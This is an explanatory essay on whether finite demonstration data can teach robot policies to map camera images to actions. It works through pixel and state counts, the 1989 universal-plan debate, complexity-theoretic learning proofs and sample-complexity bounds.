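# Whether finite data can teach a robot policy to map images to actions

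## What is the counting argument against learning actions from images?

A robot policy is a function that turns a robot's observations into its next action. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, its observations come mainly from cameras, and engineers train it on recordings of tasks done correctly. The counting argument against this approach is that, because a camera can produce far more distinct images than any dataset can hold, no amount of data can teach a policy the right action for each of them. A common reply is that people have not seen all those images either.

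### Policies, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

An observation is everything the policy receives at one moment. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence for which an observation consists of two or three colour images, a written command and the robot's joint angles. The network computes a chunk of 50 future actions from each observation, which is one second of movement at the fastest control rate of 50 actions a second. An action is a short list of numbers. In *RoboQuest* (2026), which fine-tunes a later policy, π0.5, for a simulated mobile robot, each action has 12 numbers: six for the change in the gripper's position and orientation, one for opening or closing it, three for the speed of the base and two for the torso.

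A demonstration is a recording of a task done correctly, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the long-standing way to make one, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to steer a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer logs the camera images and the robot's state. *Robot Learning* (2025), a tutorial on the open-source library LeRobot, explains one format for storing these recordings. Tables hold the joint states and actions, video files hold the camera frames, and other files hold the written task description, the frame rate and where each recording starts and ends. The tutorial's sample script records five 60-second runs at 30 frames a second, which gives 9,000 frames, each stored with the action the operator took at that moment.

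Behaviour cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to reproduce those actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the steps. One collects demonstrations, then chooses a form for the policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and a loss function L that measures how far a predicted action is from the demonstrated one. Training then adjusts θ to minimise the average of L(a, π_θ(o)) over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a. For a single pair, this means feeding the camera frame to the network, comparing the joint angles it outputs with those the operator produced, and adjusting θ slightly to reduce the difference.

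The average covers only recorded observations, so the formula doesn't determine what the policy does on an image outside the dataset. That depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning which functions it tends to produce among all those that fit the recorded pairs equally well.

"The right action" is also a simplification, because more than one action can work. People reach for the same cup sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. *Robot Learning* describes how a network that predicts a single compromise may steer between the two. Black and colleagues therefore train π0 to model a distribution of action chunks. The network starts from random numbers and shifts them in ten steps towards a plausible chunk. For the counting argument, "right" can mean any action that gets the task done.

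π0 is a vision-language-action model, that is, a policy built on a network already trained on images and text and then trained to output robot actions. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with its model RT-2, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) draws the boundary by inputs and outputs: the system must take in both images and written instructions and must generate the control commands itself, so a language model that merely picks from a list of ready-made skills does not count.

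The earlier training matters here because it adds many images for which nobody recorded an action. Karol Hausman of the RT-2 team later recalled a trial in which researchers stood a can of Coca-Cola near framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although the robot recordings had never included her. This is a single trial recounted by a developer, but it shows that such a policy's actions depend on data beyond the demonstrations.

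### The pixel count

In *RoboQuest*, π0.5 receives each of its three camera views as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. One image therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and there are 256^150,528, or about 3.5 × 10^362,507, possible images.

The policy's input space is the set of all observations its sensors could in principle produce, and this number is its size for one camera at one moment. Three cameras triple the exponent. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) feed their policy up to four camera views with up to six frames of history each, at 448 by 448 pixels, which brings the exponent to about 34.8 million.

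Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Physical Intelligence needed a year to collect them, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay in roboticist Chris Paxton's newsletter, It Can Think. At ten frames a second, 10,000 hours give 3.6 × 10^8 frames. Even if every frame were different, they would make up about one part in 10^362,499 of the single-camera input space.

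Larger datasets now exist. Xiaomi (2026) reports 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, plus more than 7,200 hours from real robots, and The Robot Report puts the training data of GEN-1, a model from the start-up Generalist AI, at half a million hours. That is 1.8 × 10^10 frames, fifty times the figure for π0, and it raises the share of possible images covered to one part in about 2 × 10^362,497. Adding the web images used to train a vision-language-action model would make little difference either, because each tenfold increase in data lowers an exponent of more than 360,000 by one.

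A single pixel can take about 16.8 million colours, so the 3.6 × 10^8 frames would be enough to show each one about twenty times. Two pixels can take 2.8 × 10^14 combinations of colours, nearly 800,000 times the number of frames.

The count appeared earlier in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016). There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images of a million pixels, so a list giving the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms (about 10^78, by their figure). Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick used this number to ask how networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can classify such images quite well. They were asking about the size of the network and set aside how fast it can learn good parameters, so their count bears only indirectly on the number of training examples.

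### Counting states of the world instead

Almost all of the 3.5 × 10^362,507 images are coloured noise that no working camera will ever record. Paxton avoids this problem in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* (It Can Think, 2026) by counting physical arrangements instead. By his count, describing a two-armed mobile robot at work takes at least 18 numbers: three for where it stands and which way it faces, one for the height of its torso, six for the position and orientation of each hand, and one for how far each gripper is open. Each object adds six more, three for position and three for orientation, so a scene with N objects has 18 + 6N dimensions.

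If each dimension can take just ten values, there are 10^(18+6N) possible states, where N is the number of objects. That is 10^24 states with one object, 10^48 with five, and 10^78 with ten, which is roughly the number of atoms in the known universe. Paxton calls the one-object figure manageable, but it is manageable only compared with the others. A robot that recorded ten new states every second would need about 3 × 10^15 years to record them all.

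The grid is coarse, too. Over a table one metre wide, ten values put neighbouring positions about ten centimetres apart. Using one-centimetre spacing for the three position coordinates of a single object would multiply the total by a thousand. The count also leaves out lighting, the shapes and materials of objects, and anything soft, such as cloth. But it includes many states in which objects hang in mid-air or pass through one another, which inflates it.

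Paxton expects scale to solve the problem, though it might take a while, and he does not treat the number as a proof that robots cannot learn. He writes that exhaustive exploration will always be impossible, but that the useful regions of the space are relatively limited, and that data collection aims to reach the regions that might matter to the robot, at a fine enough resolution. His essay is about which data is worth having, and he doubts that robots already working in narrow jobs supply much of it.

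### The argument in numbered steps

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Paxton concludes that a policy cannot learn actions from images. That conclusion requires premises beyond the counts. The full argument runs as follows.

1. To work in the world, a policy must give an acceptable action for every observation that its sensors can produce.
2. One camera at 224 by 224 pixels can produce about 3.5 × 10^362,507 different images. Counted as physical states, a scene with ten objects still has 10^78.
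3. Any dataset that people could collect holds a vanishing fraction of these.
4. The images in the dataset carry no information about the right action for an image outside it. (This is the premise that carries the weight.)
5. So, by 3 and 4, the dataset leaves the right action open for almost every image.
6. So, by 1 and 5, no amount of data can teach a policy to act correctly from images.

Premises 2 and 3 are arithmetic, and the argument needs premise 4 to draw a conclusion about learning from them. Without premise 4, a dataset could omit nearly every image and still determine what to do in all of them. For example, two measured points determine the infinitely many other points on a straight line, but only because we assume that it is a line. Premise 4 rules out any comparable assumption for camera images and robot actions.

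*How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even With Global Optima?* (2024) deliberately constructs a neural network for which premise 4 is true. The images are greyscale, with nine pixels each. An image is "dark" if all nine values are below 128 and "light" if all nine are 128 or higher, so there are 2 × 128^9 dark and light images in total. The network classifies its training images perfectly but fails when a single pixel differs from a training image by one grey level. With a training set that keeps half of the grey levels, or about 3.6 × 10^16 images, the network's accuracy over all dark and light images is 1 in 512. A rule that checks whether one particular pixel is below 128 would classify every image correctly.

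The network and the rule have the same task and images. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about how a learner treats unseen images, and it needs support separate from the arithmetic in premises 2 and 3.

Premise 1 also sets a very high standard. A kitchen robot will never encounter most of the images its camera could record, and a buyer would presumably be satisfied with a policy that acts well in nearly all the situations that do occur. How much less data such a policy needs depends on what "covering the input space" means.

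### Exact, near and probability-weighted coverage

Exact coverage is the share of possible images that occur in the dataset with exactly the same pixel values. The figure of one part in 10^362,499 measures exact coverage.

Near coverage is the share of possible observations that lie within a set distance of some training observation. Its value depends on the distance chosen and on how distance is measured. Measured in pixel values, near coverage is still tiny. If each of the 150,528 values may differ from a training frame's by up to ten levels, each frame covers at most 21^150,528 images, and 3.6 × 10^8 frames together cover at most one part in about 10^163,468 of the input space. If distance is measured in centimetres on a tabletop, the same dataset may have far higher near coverage.

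Probability-weighted coverage is the share of situations the robot encounters in use that are within a set distance of the training data. Images of coloured noise don't count towards it, because the robot never encounters them. This coverage also changes when the robot moves to a different kitchen, even if the dataset stays the same.

A robot learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands on the same mark on a table of 100 by 60 centimetres. Someone then puts the cup one centimetre to the right of the mark. If the image's 224 columns span the table's 100-centimetre length, the cup shifts by about two pixels. The new image is not in the dataset, so it has no exact coverage. Even a new image of the cup on its mark would probably have none, because sensor noise changes some pixel values from frame to frame. But the new situation has near coverage if the tolerance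 in position is one centimetre.

An action demonstrated for one cup position can fail at a nearby one. If the gripper opens one centimetre wider than the cup, it has half a centimetre of clearance on each side. When the cup is a centimetre from its demonstrated position, repeating the demonstrated motion exactly pushes a finger into the cup. The policy has to shift its action by a centimetre too, and according to premise 4, the demonstrations give it no guidance on how to do so.

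How the distance between images is measured matters as much as how large it is. Suppose the cup is plain white, 8 centimetres wide and 10 high, and viewed from the side against a dark background. It fills about 18 by 22 pixels, and the shift changes two columns of pixels at each edge, or 88 pixels out of 50,176. If each of those changes by 200 levels, the root-mean-square difference over the whole image is about 8 levels. Dimming the lamp so that every pixel value drops by 10 levels gives a difference of 10. By this measure, the dimmed image is further from the training data than the image of the moved cup, even though only the moved cup requires a different grip.

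Experiments on object position suggest that distance in centimetres is at least a relevant measure. *DemoGen* (2025) tested a policy on a 21-by-21 grid of 441 button positions and found that the area where it succeeded closely matched the positions in the demonstrations. That policy receives three-dimensional data instead of flat images because such data gave better results across positions. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2023) similarly found that methods that transfer a recorded motion to a new object position succeeded less often as the object moved away from where the demonstration took place. The paper says this is partly because a mug looks different to the camera when it is moved, even if its orientation stays the same. These methods start from one demonstration per task, so the result bears less directly on behaviour cloning with large datasets.

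The probability-weighted figure depends on where the cup tends to stand in use. A holder might keep it within a centimetre of the mark in 99 uses out of 100. If people instead put it down anywhere on the table with equal chance, it would stand that close in only about 0.05% of uses, because a circle with a radius of one centimetre covers 3.1 of the table's 6,000 square centimetres.

| Coverage by demonstrations at one mark | Cup in a holder | Cup anywhere on the table |
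|---|---|---|
| Exact: share of all possible images in the dataset | practically zero | practically zero |
| Near: share of table positions within 1 cm of the mark | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Probability-weighted: share of uses within 1 cm of the mark | 99% | 0.05% |

More demonstrations put more of the table close to a demonstrated position. With about 3,000 evenly spaced positions, every point on the table is within a centimetre of one. If a second object can also stand anywhere, there are 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million, combinations of positions. This is the same growth as in Paxton's count, applied to a single table.

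## Has counting ever shown that such a mapping cannot be stored or learned?

In 1989, AI researchers argued about the same kind of growth in universal plans, which are tables that give an agent an action for every situation it could be in. One of them proved that almost all such tables are too large to store. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published a proof about learning, which they took to rule out building human-like AI from data in any reasonable time. Both proofs cover mappings in general, and neither shows that the mapping from camera images to good robot actions is impossible to store or learn.

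The size of a stored mapping, the number of examples needed to learn it, and the computing time needed to find or use it are easy to confuse, but a proof that one is enormous doesn't show whether the other two are. A table of a million coin tosses takes a million bits to store and a million examples to learn, because no entry helps to predict another, but learning it takes hardly any computation. A secret 128-bit encryption key takes only 16 bytes to store, and a few messages with their encrypted versions are enough to identify it, but trying every key would mean testing about 3.4 × 10^38 of them.

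### Ginsberg's proof

Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan" in 1987, wanted robots to react quickly in unpredictable surroundings. A program would work out in advance what to do in each situation and store the results in a table, so the robot would only have to look up its current situation. In 1989 Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford argued in *Universal Planning* that the table would be too big. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to primitive actions, meaning actions the agent can carry out at once.

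Suppose the agent has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a actuators that are each on or off. Ginsberg assumed that the sensors are independent, so that all 2^n combinations of readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. The table then has 2^n rows. Each row can hold any of 2^a combinations of actions, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) different tables.

The agent could compute the action from the readings with a circuit instead of storing the table row by row, so Ginsberg also counted circuits. His gates have two binary inputs and one output, which allows 16 types. Choosing a type for each of g gates gives 16^g possibilities. Each of the 2g gate inputs and the a actuators must also be connected to one of the g gates or n sensors, which can be done in (g + n)^(2g+a) ways. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+a) circuits with g gates. Each circuit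 computes only one table, so if there are fewer circuits than tables, some tables have no circuit of that size.

A robot with 20 binary sensors and one binary actuator can face 2^20 = 1,048,576 situations. A table that assigns a yes or no to each one takes about a million bits to specify. In a circuit large enough to compute a typical table, each gate takes about 34 bits to describe: 4 for its type and about 15 for the source of each of its two inputs. Such a circuit therefore needs about 1,048,576 / 34, or 31,000, gates. Very few tables have much smaller circuits. Circuits of 1,000 gates can express at most about 2^24,000 of the 2^1,048,576 tables.

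Each extra sensor nearly doubles the number of gates a typical table needs. By the same calculation, that number is about 20 million for 30 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. A colour camera with 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 1,204,224 binary sensors, so a typical table for it would need about 2^1,204,203 gates.

Accepting a less exact table helps little. Ginsberg pointed out that rounding the actions, so that the robot moves 1.5 inches where 1.6 would be best, isn't enough, because even deciding whether to act takes on the order of 2^n gates. With 20 sensors, a circuit that may be wrong in a tenth of all situations must still hold about 53% of the information in a typical table, which takes some 17,000 gates.

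The counting proof shows that a mapping picked at random almost certainly needs a large circuit to store it. The proof concerns only the size of the stored mapping, not training examples or a learner, and it doesn't identify any specific task that needs a large circuit. To apply it to a real task, one has to argue that the correct mapping for that task resembles a random one.

Ginsberg gave three examples to support that step. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely, so the best move in one position is a poor guide to the best move in a similar one. The second example, taken from Schoppers, involves a baby who keeps moving the blocks that an agent is trying to stack. A person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, depending on details such as where the baby is and whose baby it is. The third example was to stack nine lettered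 blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9!, or 362,880, arrangements, and Ginsberg thought it impractical to specify an action for each unless the sensors did much of the processing.

### What Ginsberg conceded

Ginsberg concluded only that an agent cannot work out in advance what to do in every situation. He did not object to preparing an action for every situation that is reasonably likely to arise, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". He therefore left open that a table could have high probability-weighted coverage.

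He also accepted approximate tables, which sometimes give a poor action, for tasks such as locomotion and playing a video game. These tables let an agent react very quickly, but he saw as a drawback that the agent can't improve its choice by computing for longer. For tasks that require thought, he wanted the agent to plan while acting. A planning agent stores a planning program instead of a huge table, so it uses more computing time but less memory.

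Ginsberg saw that his counting argument might also rule out planning, since a computer that runs a planning program is also a collection of gates. He answered that people solve planning problems by figuring out what to do and that programs can presumably imitate them, which depends partly on the environment being predictable. But this answer weakens his case against tables, because in a predictable environment the right actions don't form a random table.

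### Chapman's reply and Blockhead

David Chapman used this admission in his reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He had co-designed Pengi, a program that plays a video game and that Ginsberg had classed as an approximate universal plan. Chapman noted that the proof applies to arbitrary functions of many inputs, whether or not they map sensor readings to actions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible because it would take computation exponential in the number of pixels, and business data processing would take computation exponential in the number of records.

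These functions can be stored and learned because they are not arbitrary. Many conceivable inputs never occur, and tests that need little computation can sort the rest into groups that a program handles the same way. Chapman expected the same to be true of the relation between perception and action.

Chapman added that Pengi, unlike a universal plan, has a memory, so it can act differently on identical sensor readings. He cited work by John Tsotsos showing that vision without memory or limits on the possible inputs would need exponentially large circuitry, and that a small amount of memory can reduce this to a size proportional to the number of pixels.

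To show how structure helps, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whichever stack of lettered blocks stands furthest to the right. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which by his count can be arranged in 45! (about 10^56) ways, and he reported that it acts correctly in every one. Its central circuit has 152 gates.

The circuit moves five markers around the image and detects what is at each one (a block and its letter, the table, or empty space), without ever receiving a description of the whole scene. To find the stack, it puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and back up by one block, then jumps it right until nothing further is there. It puts a second marker on a block with the same letter as the one at the bottom of the stack. It moves a third marker to the top of any pile on that block and moves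 the pile onto the table one block at a time. It then puts the freed block in place, moves the first marker up, and repeats these steps until that marker reaches empty space.

This routine is the same for a pile of two blocks or twenty, whatever their order. Blockhead doesn't need to tell most of the 10^56 arrangements apart, because they differ in ways that don't affect its next move.

But the 152 gates don't include the visual system, which Chapman only simulated. In principle it takes in an array of pixels, but in practice it read the blocks' positions and letters directly from the program's data. Ginsberg had complained that another researcher, Nils Nilsson, solved the fruitcake problem only by introducing sensors designed for it, and one could make a similar complaint about Blockhead. Chapman argued in defence that his markers suit many tasks and that human vision appears to offer similar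 operations, although he made an exception for reading letters in a single step.

Blockhead therefore shows that a tiny circuit can choose actions across an astronomical number of situations once another system has located the relevant objects. It does not show how large a circuit is needed to locate those objects in camera images. Chapman wrote the program himself in one day, so it is not evidence of how many examples a learner would need.

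### The same argument applied to handwritten digits

Recognizing handwritten digits tests Chapman's point on a task that does involve learning from pixels. The standard MNIST collection has 60,000 training examples, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel can take 256 values, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images. Even if all the training examples are different, they make up only about one part in 2 × 10^1883 of the possible images.

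Neural networks trained on this collection classify more than 99% of its 10,000 separate test images correctly, so learning to read digits is possible even when the training data contains only a tiny fraction of all possible images. These networks are small enough to run on a phone, whereas Ginsberg's calculation gives about 2^6,258 gates for an arbitrary yes-or-no function of the same pixels.

The test images come from the same collection as the training images, and nearly all of the 10^1888 possible images show no digit. So the networks have learned to read digits of the kind that people write, and their accuracy on noise doesn't matter here. Their success with digits refutes any argument that learning is impossible just because there are so many possible images. It doesn't show whether good robot actions depend on images as simply as the names of digits do.

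### How large are actual universal plans?

Schoppers also replied to Ginsberg. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) wrote that universal plans use memory to save time by storing reactions to classes of situations, so that the agent can respond faster on average. He accused Ginsberg of arguing from the extreme of using only time. He rejected both that extreme and the opposite one, but defended using more memory.

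In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching reactive plans, which specify actions for only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. This narrowed the dispute considerably, because Ginsberg's count covers plans for every situation, and a cache can leave out the unlikely situations.

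Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) disputed the numbers too. He rejected the assumption that the sensors are independent and counted the states that the world can actually be in. He found that a plan for w such states should on average grow in proportion to w/log w. That is still enormous, because N blocks have about N^N states, but the actual universal plans for stacking blocks grew only in proportion to N^3. With nine blocks, w is about 387 million and w/log w is about 14 million (using base-2 logarithms), while N^3 is 729. These figures omit constant factors, so they indicate growth rather than exact sizes.

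Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. A rule such as "if anything is on top of block x, move it to the table" applies to every block that x can stand for, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each. For a general domain, he estimated the size of a plan with variables as (w/log w) raised to the power 1/log_p(p + (b − 1)v). Here p is the number of conditions that must hold before an action, v is how many of those conditions introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable can stand for. Without variables, v is 0 and the exponent is 1, so the plan is no smaller. With three conditions, one new variable and nine objects, the exponent is about 0.46, which reduces 14 million to roughly 1,900.

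The estimate doesn't apply directly to a neural network, because a neural network has no explicit variables of this kind. But it gives a concrete reason why the number of states is a poor guide to the size of a mapping. Treating many objects in the same way makes the mapping smaller, and the reduction grows with the number of objects.

### What small, fast plans cannot do

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), proved a limit on universal plans for tasks that do have structure. They considered plans whose size and computing time both grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. They required only that an agent following the plan reach the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable. For some families of problems, no such plan meets even this requirement unless a widely held belief about computation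 is false.

These problems come from rewriting a logical puzzle called 3SAT as a planning task. The puzzle is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition specifies values for three of the variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. In the planning version, the starting state records which conditions are in the list. The agent can set variables and tick off conditions, and its goal is to tick off every condition.

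A solution to a puzzle with n variables takes at most 8n^3 + 2n steps, which is 8,020 for ten variables. A small, fast universal plan that always reached reachable goals would therefore solve every such puzzle in polynomial time, with one stored plan for each value of n. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly hard problems. Most complexity theorists expect the hierarchy not to collapse.

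The difficulty disappears if either the memory limit or the time limit is dropped. An exponentially large decision tree can give the right action after a short lookup. A small planner can instead compute the shortest plan at each step and output its first action, which takes little memory but possibly exponential time. Ginsberg's advice to think before acting therefore does not make these problems easy, since it only replaces storage with computing time.

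The mapping can also be far smaller if the robot may take a few extra steps than if it must always take the fewest. Bart Selman showed in 1994, under a similar assumption, that small, fast universal plans cannot always find the shortest solution in the blocks world. Blockhead works in the same kind of world with a small circuit, but it puts every block in its way on the table, without minimizing moves.

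Jonsson and Bäckström noted that an efficient universal plan exists for any problem whose shortest solutions can be found in polynomial time, and they expected that other useful classes of problems have one too. Nobody has shown whether ordinary manipulation tasks have efficient universal plans.

### A 2024 theorem about learning human behaviour

None of these results involves learning from data, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) address it in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine-learning method, present or future, and has free access to perfect data. Each data point pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. A robot demonstration is a sequence of similar pairs, so behaviour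 cloning is a narrow version of her task.

She can draw as many pairs as she likes from a distribution D and must find a program, no longer than a set length K, whose behaviour is approximately human-like. The formal standard is low. Let B be the set of all behaviours and B_s the set of those that fit situation s. With some non-negligible probability, she must find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

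where n is the maximum length of a description of a situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing at random, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some power of n. If 5 of 100 behaviours fit, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better.

The proof is a reduction, showing that a fast solution to this task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one receives samples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, efficient program is guaranteed to always predict the single bit from the string, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which of these two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does.

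A learner that succeeded on every distribution could solve Perfect-vs-Chance. We would give it the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and repeated failure would indicate that none does. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, including 3SAT. Under standard assumptions, then, no such learner is fast.

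This theorem is about computing time. It assumes that Dr. Ingenia is given her examples, and it doesn't establish how many she would need. It also doesn't show that the finished program would be large, since she is looking for a short one and van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from some computation.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The reduction requires a learner that works for any distribution D, but the claim about human-like AI concerns one particular D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the reduction therefore does not establish the claim. Human behaviour and the situations in which it occurs are highly structured. For example, natural images have regularities, and chess players mostly make legal moves. A learner might do well on such data and still fail on the artificial distributions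 that the proof needs.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would imply the same about learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, which is easy. This is Chapman's objection applied to computing time instead of circuit size.

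According to Guerzhoy, the paper and its first author, Iris van Rooij, imply in response to this objection that D matters because it is not completely arbitrary. The proof covers only distributions from which a computer can draw samples in polynomial time, and human behaviour would belong to that class if a feasible computation produces it. Guerzhoy replies that the class is still far too broad. It includes strings of symbols that no person would produce, and behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can't recover the pattern. Some distributions in the class are unlearnable, but that doesn't show that human behaviour is.

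People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and a defender could argue that some of these may be as hard to learn as encryption. Guerzhoy finds this argument incomplete, because learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down. If someone removes those steps, or withholds the secret key to a code, learning may be impossible, but the data are then no longer complete records of what people do.

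The idealised conditions don't support the claim either. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if learning is intractable with perfect, free data, it must be at least as hard with real data. That would follow if the two tasks differed only in data quality, but the proof also requires success on every distribution in the class, which may make Dr. Ingenia's task harder than the real one.

According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, what remains of the theorem is that, under standard assumptions, systems like language models cannot learn some functions that a computer can sample efficiently. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, and his objection leaves the question open. A proof that it is unlearnable would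 need a mathematical description of how people behave and would have to account for the learner's inductive bias. A proof about a kitchen robot would also have to account for inductive bias, and would need a mathematical description of the images its cameras record and how the right actions depend on them.

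## How many examples does learning theory require?

The counting argument is right about a learner that assumes nothing about its task. Theorems in learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learner can do with a given number of examples, prove this. Other theorems guarantee good performance from a modest number of examples, and the number of possible images doesn't appear in them. The two sets of theorems rest on different assumptions about how the right actions depend on the images, so they don't conflict.

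### Learning with no assumptions

Three binary sensors have eight possible combinations of readings, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions that assign a yes or a no to every combination. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for six combinations. Four functions still fit, because each of the two remaining answers could be a yes or a no. Two of those four functions give a yes for the seventh combination, and two give a no. If all 256 functions were equally likely to begin with, the learner has a 50% chance of getting the seventh answer right, whatever method it uses.

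The same holds for any number of inputs. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996. Every learning method does equally well on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged over all possible target functions, so a method that beats guessing on some targets must do worse than guessing on others.

This also gives a minimum number of examples. If the examples cover at most half of the possible inputs, the learner has to guess on the rest and gets half of those guesses wrong on average, so its expected error rate is at least a quarter. To get below that rate with a camera of 224 by 224 pixels, it would need more than 1.8 × 10^362,507 examples. Premise 4 of the counting argument, that the recorded images carry no information about the others, is therefore true if every mapping from images to actions is equally likely.

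Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, cite work by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues in which networks memorised a training set with random labels but failed to generalise to test data. The same networks generalised well when the labels were real.

Lin and colleagues point out that almost all functions look completely random, and that human brains would fail to implement them just as neural networks would. But nobody needs a robot to learn a randomly chosen mapping, so the useful question is how much one has to assume about the mapping before the number of examples becomes manageable.

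### Assuming only that the function is smooth

A natural first assumption is that similar observations call for similar actions. Let each of d inputs run from 0 to 1, and suppose the output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. If we divide the input space into cells with sides of length ε, one example in each cell is enough to predict the output everywhere to within ε, because every point is within ε of the example in its cell. This takes (1/ε)^d examples.

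| Number of inputs, d | Examples for ε = 0.1 | Examples for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| 150,528 | 10^150,528 | 10^301,056 |

A learner could space the examples somewhat more widely, but it can't avoid the exponential growth. If a region has no example, the function might have a small bump there that examples elsewhere would not reveal. The 3.6 × 10^8 frames in π0's demonstrations would be enough for eight inputs at ε = 0.1, but not for nine.

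Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the corresponding result for neural networks, whose size has to grow roughly like (1/ε)^(d/r), where r measures how smooth the function is. A smoother function has a larger r and needs a smaller network. But with ε = 0.1 and d = 150,528 inputs, r would have to be about 15,000 to reduce the network size to 10^10. For ordinary classes of smooth functions, no approximation method avoids the exponential dependence on d.

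In 1993 Andrew Barron studied functions in which rapid oscillations play only a limited part, as measured by a constant C. He proved that a network with N hidden neurons can approximate such a function with a mean squared error of at most about 4C²/N, a bound in which the number of inputs, d, does not appear explicitly. But the condition on the function becomes stricter as inputs are added, so the difficulty is now in the assumption about the function instead of the size of the network. One way for a function to satisfy the condition is to have well-behaved derivatives up to order d/2 + 2, which is 75,266 for the camera.

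The assumption that the correct action varies smoothly with pixel values is also doubtful for a robot. Moving the white cup changed the image less than dimming the lamp did, but moving the cup required a different grip.

### Counting policies instead of images

A different kind of theorem counts the policies that training can choose from. Call this set H and the number of policies in it |H|. Suppose that at least one of them always gives an acceptable action, and that training finds one that is right on all m examples. If the examples are independent draws from the situations the robot will meet, and

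m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy is wrong in at most a share ε of new situations. Here ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated chance of an unrepresentative set of examples.

The proof considers bad policies, meaning those that are wrong more than a share ε of the time. A bad policy gets a single random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad policies, so the chance that at least one of them gets every example right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

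Suppose 10,000 bits are enough to describe any policy in the set. Then |H| is at most 2^10,000, so ln|H| is at most about 6,931. With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives m ≥ 100 × (6,931 + 4.6), or about 690,000 examples. If no policy in the set is perfect, we can instead require every policy's error rate on the examples to be within 0.01 of its true error rate. A similar proof then gives about 35 million examples.

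The number of possible images appears in neither calculation. It enters the bound only if H contains every possible mapping. There are 2^X ways to assign a yes or a no to X images, so ln|H| is about 0.69X. With ε = 0.01, the formula then gives about 69 times as many examples as there are images. The counting argument is a special case of this bound, in which the learner considers every possible table.

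A neural network with ten million parameters of 16 bits each has 2^160,000,000 possible settings. With the same ε and δ, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10^10 examples, about 30 times the number of frames in π0's demonstrations. At ten frames a second, GEN-1's half a million hours would exceed that number if every frame counted as an independent example. Ten million parameters is small for a vision-language-action model, so the formula would require more examples for a typical one.

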